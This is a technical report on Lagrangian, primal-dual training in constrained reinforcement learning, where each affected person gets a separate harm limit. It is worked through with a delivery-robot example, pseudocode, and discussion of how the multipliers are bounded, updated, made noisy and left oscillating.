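# Lagrangian and primal-dual training with a separate harm limit for each affected person

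## Separate harm limits and the multipliers that enforce them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a program, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it can expect. Constrained reinforcement learning adds other numbers, called costs, and limits the expected value of each. Lagrangian training, also known as primal-dual training, is a widely used way to find behaviour that earns the most reward within those limits. It multiplies each cost by its own weight, subtracts the results from the reward, and adjusts both the weights and the behaviour during training.

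When the constraints are on harm to people, each affected person can have their own limit. Separate limits prevent one household or patient from bearing nearly all the harm while the total still looks acceptable.

### Policy, harm cost and limit

An agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters θ. R(π) is the expected total reward under π from an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. A discount factor γ just below 1 often makes later rewards count for slightly less. The harm cost J_i(π) is the expected harm that the policy causes to person i, per episode or per step. The limit d_i is the highest harm cost allowed for person i.

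A decision problem with states, actions, a reward and several costs that must each stay under a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the standard form to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With one cost per person it reads:

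maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every person i.

The harm cost is an average over all possible outcomes, so a policy can respect the limit and still sometimes harm person i badly. Kushwaha and colleagues list stricter alternatives, including a ceiling that holds at every step and a cap on the average of the worst outcomes. The standard form can also cap the probability of an injury. If the cost is 1 when person i suffers an injury that ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, then J_i is (ignoring discounting) the probability of that injury, and d_i is the cap on it.

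Suppose a robot delivers parcels over the same ground many times a day and has three routes. The route past household A saves 4 minutes compared with a detour that disturbs nobody, and the route past household B saves 3. Each pass causes the household one unit of disturbance. A policy is two numbers, the fraction a of trips that go past A and the fraction b that go past B, and the remaining trips take the detour. The reward is 4a + 3b minutes saved per trip, and the harm per trip is a for household A and b for household B. The limits are a ≤ 0.3 and b ≤ 0.2.

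The best allowed policy uses both allowances in full, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and saves 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 minutes per trip. The robot takes the detour on the other half of its trips. This policy has to randomize, because a robot that takes the same route every time either breaks a limit or always takes the detour and saves no time. Altman showed that a finite CMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and that this policy may also need to mix actions to meet several limits exactly.

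### Multipliers as prices

The Lagrangian folds the limits into the objective. It gives each person i a multiplier λ_i, which is a weight that can be zero or positive but never negative:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i).

When the multipliers are fixed, the terms λ_i d_i are constants, so maximizing L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The reward at each step is the task reward minus the sum over people of λ_i times the harm to person i, and any standard algorithm can be used. Training finds the multipliers by raising λ_i while person i's harm cost exceeds that person's limit and lowering it otherwise. The order of updates varies between algorithms.

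For the robot, collecting terms gives

L = (4 − λ_A) a + (3 − λ_B) b + 0.3 λ_A + 0.2 λ_B.

Each route now has a net value: 4 − λ_A minutes past A, 3 − λ_B past B, and 0 for the detour. The best response to given multipliers is to take whichever route nets the most. The resulting maximum of L, as a function of the multipliers alone, is the dual function:

g(λ) = max(4 − λ_A, 3 − λ_B, 0) + 0.3 λ_A + 0.2 λ_B.

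With both multipliers at zero, g is 4, the saving of a robot with no limits. For any multipliers, g is at least 1.8, because the best allowed policy breaks no limit and so has a Lagrangian at least as large as its reward. The dual problem is to minimize g. At λ_A = 4 and λ_B = 3, every route nets zero and g = 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, the lowest possible value. Raising either multiplier from there only increases the last two terms. Lowering both by m raises the maximum by m but reduces the other terms by only 0.5m, so g still rises.

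The multipliers, 4 for household A and 3 for household B, are the reward given up per unit of harm spared to each household. Raising A's limit from 0.30 to 0.31 therefore saves the robot another 0.04 minutes per trip. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) call the best achievable reward, as a function of the limits, the perturbation function. The multipliers are its slopes. Kushwaha and colleagues call a multiplier a "price" and read a high one as a sign that the agent sacrifices a lot of reward to keep the constrained quantity low. A multiplier doesn't measure how much the person minds the harm; A's is higher than B's only because the route past A is quicker.

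A limit that does not bind does not reduce the best achievable return, and its multiplier is zero. This follows from complementary slackness, which means that at the solution, for every person, either λ_i = 0 or J_i = d_i. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states this condition for CMDPs with any number of constraints. A limit is active if the best allowed policy meets it exactly and its multiplier is above zero. Suppose household B goes away for the summer and accepts a limit of 0.8. The robot then passes A on 0.3 of its trips and B on the other 0.7, never takes the detour, and saves 3.3 minutes. B's limit does not bind, so its multiplier is zero. A's multiplier drops from 4 to 1, although nothing about household A has changed, because an extra pass by A now replaces a trip past B that was already saving 3 minutes.

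### Why suitable multipliers exist

In the example, the smallest value of the dual function equals the best allowed reward. In general, it could be higher. The difference is called the duality gap, and when it is positive, no choice of multipliers gives the weighted problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. Textbook theory guarantees a gap of zero for concave objectives over convex sets. Constrained reinforcement learning lacks that structure because both reward and harm depend on products of action probabilities over many steps.

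Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is nevertheless zero if rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds. That condition requires a single policy that keeps everyone's harm below their limit by at least some margin ξ > 0. Their proof describes a policy by the share of (discounted) time it spends in each combination of state and action, rather than by its action probabilities. Reward and harm are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies and any blend of their shares, there is a third policy with exactly the blended shares, so its reward and its harm to each person are blended in the same proportions. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and a classical theorem then implies that the gap is zero. In the robot example, the shares are a, b and 1 − a − b.

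A neural network cannot represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bounded the resulting loss. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within ε, the time shares change by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. A rich enough network can make the loss as small as desired, but a longer horizon (γ nearer 1) requires a closer match.

The zero-gap guarantee fails when the limits must hold under every plausible model of how the environment responds, a requirement found in robust constrained reinforcement learning. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem of this kind with a positive gap, which closes when the range of plausible models shrinks to a single one. Even when the gap is zero, the right multipliers may not yield the right policy, because a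 zero gap only means that the original and dual problems have the same optimal value. At multipliers of 4 and 3, every route nets zero, so a robot that passes A on every trip maximizes the Lagrangian just as well as the robot that keeps to the limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a lack of convexity does not cause this problem, since the gap is zero.

### How large the multipliers can get

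The Slater condition also bounds the multipliers. Let π_s be a policy that keeps everyone at least ξ under their limit, and let P be the reward of the best allowed policy. With a zero gap, no policy's Lagrangian at the best multipliers exceeds P. Applied to π_s, this gives

P ≥ R(π_s) + Σ_i λ_i (d_i − J_i(π_s)) ≥ R(π_s) + ξ Σ_i λ_i,

and so

Σ_i λ_i ≤ (P − R(π_s)) / ξ.

The sum of the multipliers is at most the reward gap to the Slater policy, divided by the margin ξ. The robot's obvious Slater policy is to take the detour every time. This leaves A 0.3 under its limit and B 0.2 under, so ξ = 0.2 and the bound is 1.8/0.2 = 9. The true sum is 7. The bound is loose because it treats A's margin as if it were only 0.2. A policy that passes A on a tenth of trips and never passes B leaves both households 0.2 under their limits and saves 0.4 minutes. Its bound is (1.8 − 0.4)/0.2 = 7, which equals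 the true sum.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove the bound for a CMDP with a single constraint. Other papers prove the version for the sum over many constraints in several related settings. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves it for learning from recorded data, and *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) proves it for one-step choices, such as the robot's choice of route. For tasks that never end, where harm counts per step, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) proves that the duality gap is zero and the multiplier is bounded, under its own conditions on the environment.

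The bound does not grow just because more people have limits, since it covers the sum of the multipliers. It is the same for ten thousand households as for two if the gap and the margin stay the same. The margin is the smallest slack that anyone has under the Slater policy, so one person with a very tight limit loosens the bound for everybody. Estimation error also reduces the margin. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) derive a bound of this kind for classifiers trained on a finite sample (supervised learning, with no sequence of actions). They subtract the sampling error from the margin before dividing, so the bound gives no guarantee if the error is as large as the margin.

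The bound shows how high a training program must let the multipliers rise. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) shows that the gap stays at zero when the program caps the sum of the multipliers at the episode length divided by the Slater margin. If the cap were too low, such as 5 for the sum of the robot's two multipliers, at least one multiplier would have to stay below the minutes that its route saves. The time saved by passing that household would then always outweigh the penalty, and the robot would never take the detour.

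Ding and colleagues call the Slater condition mild in many applications, because designers usually know of a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. For harm limits, that policy is often to do nothing, provided that inaction hurts nobody, as with a parcel robot but not an ambulance dispatcher. The condition also requires a single policy that leaves room under everyone's limit at once, and meeting each limit separately does not show that such a policy exists. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar case, with several behaviour limits on a single simulated agent. Training met each limit alone, but doing the task under all of them together was much harder. A modified training scheme eventually found a policy that met them all.

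### One total limit instead of two

A designer might prefer to limit the total harm instead. In the example, the two separate limits allow 0.5 disturbances per trip between them, so the natural total limit is a + b ≤ 0.5. The robot then saves 2.0 minutes per trip, up from 1.8, by putting all 0.5 disturbances per trip on household A and none on B. That is two-thirds more than A's own limit would have allowed.

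This happens because a total limit has a single multiplier, which settles at 4 and penalizes harm to anyone at the same rate. With that penalty, the route past B nets −1 minute, so the robot stops using it. Harm then falls on the person whose harm saves the most time per unit. Separate limits prevent this but add 0.2 minutes per trip.

The same distinction appears in work on teams of agents. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) studies several learning agents under a shared constraint, where each agent normally receives an equal share of the penalty. Its method learns these shares instead, so that some agents take more responsibility for the constraint than others. The multiplier still tracks only the aggregate cost. The shares divide the penalty among the agents that act, so dividing it more fairly would not stop the harm from falling on a single bystander.

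Setting a separate harm limit for each person requires measuring each person's harm separately. In automated driving, many motion planners compute risk from the vehicle's own perspective or assume that a situation is equally risky for everyone involved. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that minimizing risk in this way does not reduce the risk to each road user, and proposes a planner that can switch between all road users' perspectives.

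### Fixed weights on other people's wellbeing

An older approach uses fixed weights on other agents' welfare instead of harm limits. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds other agents' expected future returns to a learning agent's reward, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that the designer chooses. In one of its grid-world experiments, three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The learning agent walks through the garden when its coefficient for agent 2 is 0 and around it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects the garden from everyone but forces agent 3 to take the long way too.

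A second experiment varied the coefficient more finely. With a smaller coefficient, the first agent returned a key that the second needed, which helped the second a great deal and lost the first little reward. With a larger one, the first agent hauled materials for the second and gave up so much of its own reward that the average for the two fell. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the right coefficients may be hard to determine, partly because agents' rewards are on different scales.

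The delivery robot example illustrates the difficulty. If both households have the same fixed weight, the robot goes past A on every trip when that weight is below 4 and takes the detour on every trip when it is above 4. No fixed pair of weights, equal or unequal, makes a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 the robot's only best policy.

| Rule for the robot | Trips past A | Trips past B | Minutes saved per trip |
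|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Separate limits of 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| One total limit of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fixed weight of 3.5 on each household's harm | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Fixed weight of 4.5 on each household's harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger problems have more routes between the extremes, and behaviour changes in smaller steps, but the designer still has to guess how much harm each weight will produce. Paternain and colleagues note that weights and harm are not related in a straightforward way, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. They also show that weights and limits give the same set of trade-offs when the duality gap is zero. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on what the designer can specify. For harm to a particular person, a maximum is usually easier to state and defend than a rate for trading that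 harm against minutes.

Fixed weights do have one advantage, because they keep penalizing harm below the limit. Once a person's harm cost is under d_i and the multiplier has fallen to zero, nothing in the Lagrangian favors reducing that person's harm further, even when doing so would barely affect the main objective.

### Where the evidence comes from

No published study appears to train a policy under a separate harm limit for each affected person. The closest is *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026), in which a system is trained to decide which base station serves each phone in a mobile network. Every switch to another station (a handover) can briefly interrupt a user's service, so each user has a handover budget and a multiplier. The reward at each step is the service quality minus the sum of each user's multiplier times that user's handovers. Each base station also has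 an energy budget and a multiplier.

The structure is the same as above, with interrupted service in place of harm, but two differences affect how far the results apply. First, all users have the same budget, a fixed share of the time slots. Second, the budgets must hold on every run, which the penalties alone do not ensure. When in use, the system therefore blocks any action that would break a budget, so its compliance after training does not show whether the multipliers work.

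*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses one multiplier per individual. It trains a mediator that acts for the agents that commit to it, under constraints that give each agent a reason to commit. One type of these incentive constraints lowers the rewards of agents that don't commit, which is close to the opposite of a harm limit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) does limit the risk to real people, but without learned multipliers. It sets a maximum acceptable risk that the car may exceed only if it has no other option. For instance, the car stays behind a group of cyclists when overtaking them would be too risky.

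Most of what researchers know about how multipliers behave in training comes from less closely related problems, which have several safety costs on one simulated robot, one service guarantee per network user, or one loss limit per training example. The algebra is the same in all of them, because a CMDP defines a cost the same way whether it stands for a person, a motor or a data point. The numerical results may well not carry over, because results from a robot with three or four safety costs are weak evidence about a thousand households, and a limit on a training example's loss involves no sequence of actions.

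## One round of training, from measured harm to a new policy

Lagrangian training repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times. In each round the agent runs its current policy, and the training program measures the harm to each person, adjusts the multipliers, and then adjusts the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out this cycle for a single cost. Extended to N people, it looks like this:

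```
start with a policy θ, value estimators V_0 ... V_N, and every λ_i = 0
repeat:
    run the policy for M episodes
        record the reward and each person's harm at every step
    for each person i whose harm was measured:
        J_i = average harm to person i per episode
        λ_i = max(0, λ_i + η (J_i − d_i))
    for each recorded action:
        A_0 = its advantage in reward            (using V_0)
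        A_i = its advantage in harm to person i  (using V_i)
        A   = (A_0 − Σ λ_i A_i) / (1 + Σ λ_i)
    change θ so that actions with a higher A become more likely
    refit V_0 ... V_N to the recorded rewards and harms
```

A value estimator, or critic, is a network that predicts how much reward (or harm to one person) will follow from a given state. An action's advantage is how much more reward or harm follows from it than from the policy's average choice in the same state. The policy step moves θ along the average of A × ∇ log π(action | state). The limits d_i don't appear in A, so they affect the policy only through the multipliers.

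In the delivery robot example, suppose both multipliers start at 1 and the multiplier step size η is 0.5. In a batch of 20 trips, the robot passes household A 10 times and household B twice. The measured harms are 0.5 and 0.1, against limits of 0.3 and 0.2, so λ_A rises to 1.1 and λ_B falls to 0.95. A trip past A now nets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 minutes, a trip past B nets 2.05, and the detour nets 0. The average over the batch is 1.655. Before the division, the combined advantages are +1.245 for A's route, +0.395 for B's and −1.655 for the detour. The update makes trips past A more likely, although A's harm already exceeds its limit, because A's multiplier is still far below the 4 minutes that the route saves. It will take more rounds of violation for the multiplier to reach 4.

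### What to record as harm

The simplest score counts all harm to person i, including harm that the agent did not cause or could not prevent. If trucks on a nearby road already make more noise than a household's limit allows, no policy can meet that limit.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, point out that penalizing unavoidable violations makes the multipliers grow indefinitely and destabilizes learning. They instead describe three ways to compare the agent with a default policy, such as braking. The weakest raises the limit to the average violation the default policy would cause. The default meets this limit, so it is always achievable, but the agent can do worse than the default in some starting situations if it does better in others. A stricter score compares the two policies' expected violations in every state the agent visits. The strictest, counterfactual harm, replays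 the same chance events with the default policy in control and counts only the agent's violations in excess of the default's.

Suppose ice and dry road are equally likely. The learned policy does 2 units of damage on ice and none on dry road, while the default does 1 unit on either. Both have an expected damage of 1 unit, so the second score is zero. Counterfactual harm counts the extra unit on ice but does not subtract the unit saved on dry road, so it averages 0.5.

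Vaskov and colleagues tested these scores on a simulated rover with uncertain road friction and on a tractor-trailer that had to park. Their constraints produced safer policies than existing formulations did. The constraints concerned the vehicle's safety and did not involve separate people. The tests relied on a simulator that could replay the same friction under different actions.

Outside a simulator, nobody observes what would have happened under the default. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) face this problem in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which defines harm in medicine as a worse outcome than a baseline treatment would have given. In their invented example, four patients are each treated twice, with either surgery or medication each time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the cases. Switching to medication for the second treatment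 lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

A patient receives only one of the treatments at a time, so the correlation between the two possible outcomes cannot be estimated from the data. Li and colleagues have to assume a value, and the harm rate depends heavily on it. If surgery is better by 1 point on average and each outcome has a standard deviation of 2, their formula gives a harm rate of 36% at a correlation of 0 and 13% at 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values. Their method also uses a fixed penalty on harm instead of a learned multiplier. Its harm rate describes all patients in the same state, so in the loop above it would give a limit per type of patient, which is weaker than a limit per person.

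The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of limit. A careless default policy makes a careless agent look harmless.

### Updating the multipliers

The multiplier update is a gradient descent step on the dual problem. The slope of L with respect to λ_i is −(J_i − d_i), and the update moves λ_i in the opposite direction, so the only measurement it requires is the average harm.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, says designers usually start the multipliers at zero. It also notes that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which the multipliers keep their starting values. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how hard it is to guess values that work. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while meeting behavioural requirements, such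 as staying off lava, and tried seven fixed weights for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that did the task well and met both, while with three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that did the task well and met them all.

If the multipliers start at zero, the first policy update gives harm almost no weight. A larger starting value or a larger η protects people sooner. But according to *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the open-source training library OmniSafe, the reward falls if either is too large, and the agent may break its limits if either is too small. The guide also lists tasks with several costs among the method's difficulties, and its standard update has one cost and one multiplier.

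The order of updates matters too. In a simultaneous scheme, the policy step uses the old multipliers and the multiplier step uses the old policy's harm. In an alternating scheme, whichever step comes second uses the result of the first. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) present the simultaneous scheme as the simplest, and their software library for constrained deep learning, *Cooper*, also offers alternating updates.

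*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) summarizes the case for alternating updates. In smooth bilinear games, where the objective is linear in each side's variables, simultaneous updates diverge and alternating ones stay bounded. The delivery robot's Lagrangian has this form, apart from the limits on the values of its probabilities and multipliers. In the simplest such game, L = xy, each simultaneous step of size 0.1 moves (x, y) about 0.5% further from the solution. Real training problems are rarely bilinear, but alternating requires no extra batch if the multipliers are updated first, as in the loop above, because both steps then use the same one. Updating the policy first and then measuring the new policy's harm would require a second batch.

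### One value estimator per person

A program could add up the penalties first and train a single value estimator on the result, reward − Σ λ_i × harm_i. This approach needs only one network, however many people there are. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) and *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) both analyze algorithms that use it with N multipliers.

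The drawback of a combined estimator is that its correct prediction changes whenever a multiplier does. Suppose that, from some state, the policy will earn 10 more units of reward and do 5 more units of harm to household A. With λ_A = 1, the combined estimator should predict 5. If λ_A rises to 2, it should predict 0, even though neither the policy nor the household has changed. Until the network learns the new value, it gives the policy wrong advantages. Separate estimators would still correctly predict 10 and 5, and only the weight on the harm estimate would change. Stooke and colleagues use separate estimators because their multiplier may change rapidly. Roy and colleagues do the same with several constraints.

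Separate estimators require more computation as N grows, so a common alternative is one network with many outputs. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small version of this, with one output for the main objective and another for the constraint. It keeps a separate multiplier for each acting agent, not for each person affected. Sharing a network doesn't help with scarce data, though. *SafeDreamer* (2023), a method that plans with a learned model of the environment, reports that sparse and unevenly distributed costs make a cost estimator hard to train. If the agent rarely harms someone, the training data for that person's estimator is almost all zeros.

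Some methods have no value estimators. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), widely used to fine-tune language models, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one by its difference from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that this division distorts the weights on reward and costs if they are combined first. Every multiplier affects the shared standard deviation, so raising one person's multiplier would also change the effective weight on the reward and on everyone else's harm. They instead standardize the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

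They tested both versions on a driving benchmark with three constraints, each with a target of 99% compliance. When the program combined the signals first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance reached only 88.7% on the benchmark's real scenes. Standardizing first raised this to 92.8%, still below the target. Standardizing also changes what a multiplier means. An injury with a 1% chance per attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so dividing by it makes each injury count ten times as much. The multiplier is then no longer the penalty per unit of harm, and multipliers for people with different injury rates are not directly comparable.

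### How fast the multipliers should move

Convergence proofs usually require the value estimator, the policy and the multiplier to learn at different speeds. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the value estimator learns fastest and the multiplier slowest. For example, step sizes in round k of k^−0.6 for the value estimator, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier would satisfy the usual conditions. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so learning never stalls, and its squares have a finite sum, so noise averages out. The policy's step size also becomes negligible relative to the value estimator's, and the multiplier's relative to the policy's.

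This order gives the policy time to settle between changes in the multipliers. The policy stays close to the best response to the current λ, so the measured violations are close to the slopes of the dual function g. That function is convex, so small steps down its slopes lead to its minimum. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a proof of this kind for a multiplier that varies by state, in which the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum if the step sizes are suitably ordered.

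Multipliers that change slowly also make a single combined value estimator more reasonable, because its target hardly moves. But Stooke and colleagues note that the policy may break its limits many times before a slow penalty takes full effect. In a simulator this only uses up computing time, but if the agent trains among real people, the violations harm them.

Practical programs often depart from the theory, for example by using fixed step sizes, which do not meet the conditions in the proofs. In one of Roy and colleagues' environments, the step size was fixed at 0.03 for the multipliers and 0.0003 for the policy, and the program updated the multipliers only a tenth as often as the policy. The two step sizes apply to different quantities, so their ratio doesn't show whether the multipliers or the policy changed faster.

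The policy's step size can also adapt to the multipliers. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a simulated car with the multiplier held fixed. A policy step size of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was 1, and worse when it was 5. Their analysis gives a reason. The gradient of the Lagrangian can change at a rate of up to

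L(λ) = L_R + Σ_i λ_i L_i,

where L_R and L_i bound how quickly the gradients of the reward and of each cost change with θ. The larger the multipliers, the sooner a gradient goes out of date as θ moves, and the shorter the step should be. Minimizing their error bounds gives a step of 1/(2L(λ)) or, from a different bound, one proportional to 1/L(λ)². The derivation assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which Chen and colleagues admit is generally false in reinforcement learning.

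L_R and L_i take a lot of computation to estimate, so the practical version for one constraint uses H₁/(λ + H₂), where the designer chooses the constants H₁ and H₂, or a similar formula with the square. Chen and colleagues used the same constants in four simulated tasks. With PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, the adaptive steps beat every constant step size in two tasks and roughly matched the best one in the other two. They were also less sensitive to tuning. When the team scaled the settings up and down on one task, the average return was 514 for constant steps and about 530 for both adaptive rules, whose returns varied less than half as much. However, the first rule exceeded the harm limit of 10, with average measured harm of 11.0, compared with 9.0 for constant steps.

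### Dividing the gradient by 1 + Σλ_i

A large multiplier also makes the policy gradient large, and one oversized step can ruin a policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the gradient by 1 + λ. With N people, the divisor becomes 1 + Σ λ_i. The reward then has weight 1/(1 + Σ λ_i), person i's harm has weight λ_i/(1 + Σ λ_i), and the weights sum to 1.

The division keeps the direction of the gradient and the balance between reward and harm the same. In plain gradient ascent it is equivalent to shortening the step, and it matches Chen and colleagues' first rule with H₂ = 1. A program that uses both the division and that rule makes the same correction twice.

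With many people, the reward's share can become tiny. If 100 people each have a multiplier of 0.5, the sum is 50 and the reward keeps 1/51 of the weight. Some changes to the policy improve the task without affecting anyone, such as a quicker way to load parcels. The policy would now learn them 51 times more slowly than with all multipliers at zero, unless the optimizer compensates. (Adam, a common choice, divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so undoes much of the rescaling.)

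Roy and colleagues instead limit the weights by passing one learned score per constraint through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible limit, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps. Without normalization, the multiplier kept growing until the value estimator diverged and performance collapsed. Normalization kept both the multiplier and the value estimator bounded. But a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even limits that don't bind reduce the reward's weight. With 100 people and equal scores, that weight is 1/101.

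This crowding-out helps explain why several behaviour limits together can block a task that each of them allows alone. Roy and colleagues took an agent with five such limits and added a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. They then weighted the reward by either its own weight or the new constraint's weight, whichever was larger. With this change, the agent could learn the task within its limits. The drawback, when the limits are on harm to people, is that the task competes with those limits while the agent is still failing at it.

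### Noisy measurements, missing people and clipping at zero

Measured harm is an estimate of J_i, and the estimate is poor when the harm is rare. Suppose person i's limit is one injury per 100 episodes, the policy meets it exactly, and each round has 100 episodes. About 37% of rounds then contain no injury to that person, and their multiplier falls. In the other rounds it stays the same or rises. The standard deviation of the estimate is about as large as the limit itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the limit would take 10,000 episodes per round.

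Reusing older episodes gives a larger sample, but those episodes came from earlier policies. When Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers frequently, using large samples that included old data, they saw significant overshoot. In the environment described above, they settled on updating the multipliers once every 2,000 steps, using only data from the latest 2,000 steps.

With thousands of people, many will be missing from any one batch. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, face the same problem when fine-tuning language models with a separate loss limit and multiplier for each training example. They update only the multipliers of the examples in the current batch. For people, the program has to distinguish between someone who was unharmed and someone whose harm nobody measured. If person i was not there, zero is a correct measurement and should count. If the data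 are missing, the multiplier should stay unchanged. Suppose a person's harm is always 0.4, their limit is 0.3, and half the rounds lack data on them. Recording the gaps as zeros gives an average of 0.2, so their multiplier tends to fall even though their harm exceeds the limit in every round.

Noise also has a one-sided effect on people whose limits don't bind. Suppose person i's true harm is below the limit by a margin m. Without noise, their multiplier would fall to zero and stay there. With noise, some rounds show harm above the limit and push the multiplier up, while clipping at zero cancels part of the downward pushes. The multiplier therefore hovers slightly above zero. If the measurement noise has standard deviation s, the multiplier behaves like a random walk with an average step of −ηm, a variance of η²s² per step, and a floor at zero. Its long-run average is roughly

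ηs² / (2m).

With η = 0.05, s = 0.2 and m = 0.05, the formula gives 0.02 per person, or 2 in total for 100 people. It is an approximation that treats the walk as continuous and ignores the policy's response to the multipliers. For independent, normally distributed noise, a more accurate calculation gives about 0.015 per person, or 1.5 in total.

Multipliers that total 2 cut the reward's share of the rescaled gradient to a third, even though nobody's limit binds. This excess grows with the number of people, unlike the Slater bound on the sum of the true multipliers. The small penalties discourage harm below the limits, as fixed weights also do. But among people equally far below their limits, they protect each person in proportion to how noisy that person's measurements are, which is a poor reason to protect one person more than another. Halving η halves the excess but slows the response to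 real violations. Averaging over four times as many episodes cuts the excess to a quarter.

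## Why multipliers oscillate and limits are overshot

Noise helps keep multipliers from settling, but harm and multipliers would tend to swing around their final values even if the training program could measure everyone's harm exactly. Each upward swing in harm would take it over the limit again. The case of a single affected person shows why.

### Harm as a weight on a spring

Suppose a policy has one adjustable setting, x, which is also the harm it causes to one person, between 0 and 1. The reward is −(h/2)(x − 1)², so it is highest at x = 1, and the stiffness h sets how hard it pulls x toward 1. The person's limit is d. If training takes many small steps, the two updates become rates of change:

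ẋ = h(1 − x) − λ

λ̇ = α(x − d)

A dot means the rate of change over training time, and the dual rate α does the job of the multiplier step size η. Differentiating the equation for ẋ and substituting the one for λ̇ gives

ẍ + hẋ + α(x − d) = 0.

A weight on a spring follows the same equation. The spring pulls x toward the limit with strength α, and h acts as friction. Gradient ascent with a fixed penalty has no momentum, so x would move to its best value and stop. The learned multiplier adds momentum because it changes only gradually and keeps pushing x in the same direction after x has passed the limit.

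In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general version for any number of parameters. In this report's notation, with the dual rate included, it reads

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + α(J − d)∇J = 0, where A = −∇²R + λ∇²J.

Here ∇J is the harm gradient, and ∇² is a matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The equation describes a limit that the policy must meet exactly, but it also holds for an upper limit on harm as long as the multiplier stays above zero.

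Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. They add a kinetic term, ½|θ̇|², to a potential term, ½α(J − d)², and show that the total changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, this rate is negative whichever way the parameters move, so the system keeps losing energy. If the parameters and the multiplier also stay bounded, the system comes to rest with harm at the limit.

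The friction therefore comes from curvature. It is positive when extra harm brings less and less reward, or when harm rises faster and faster as the parameters change. In the delivery robot example, reward and harm are both linear in the fractions a and b, so A is zero and nothing damps the swings. The same is true of any CMDP described by the share of time spent in each state and action. A neural network's parameters add curvature, but that curvature can be positive or negative. Platt and Barr ran into this problem when they used multipliers to decode noisy signals. Their objective was linear and one constraint was nonlinear, and the system oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty.

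### A multiplier that lags behind the harm

As long as it stays above zero, a multiplier that starts at zero equals α times the sum of all past values of harm minus limit. It therefore rises while harm is above the limit, even if harm is falling fast, and peaks when harm returns to the limit and the person no longer needs the extra protection. Harm then drops well below the limit. The multiplier falls only during this period, so it is at its lowest when harm climbs back to the limit.

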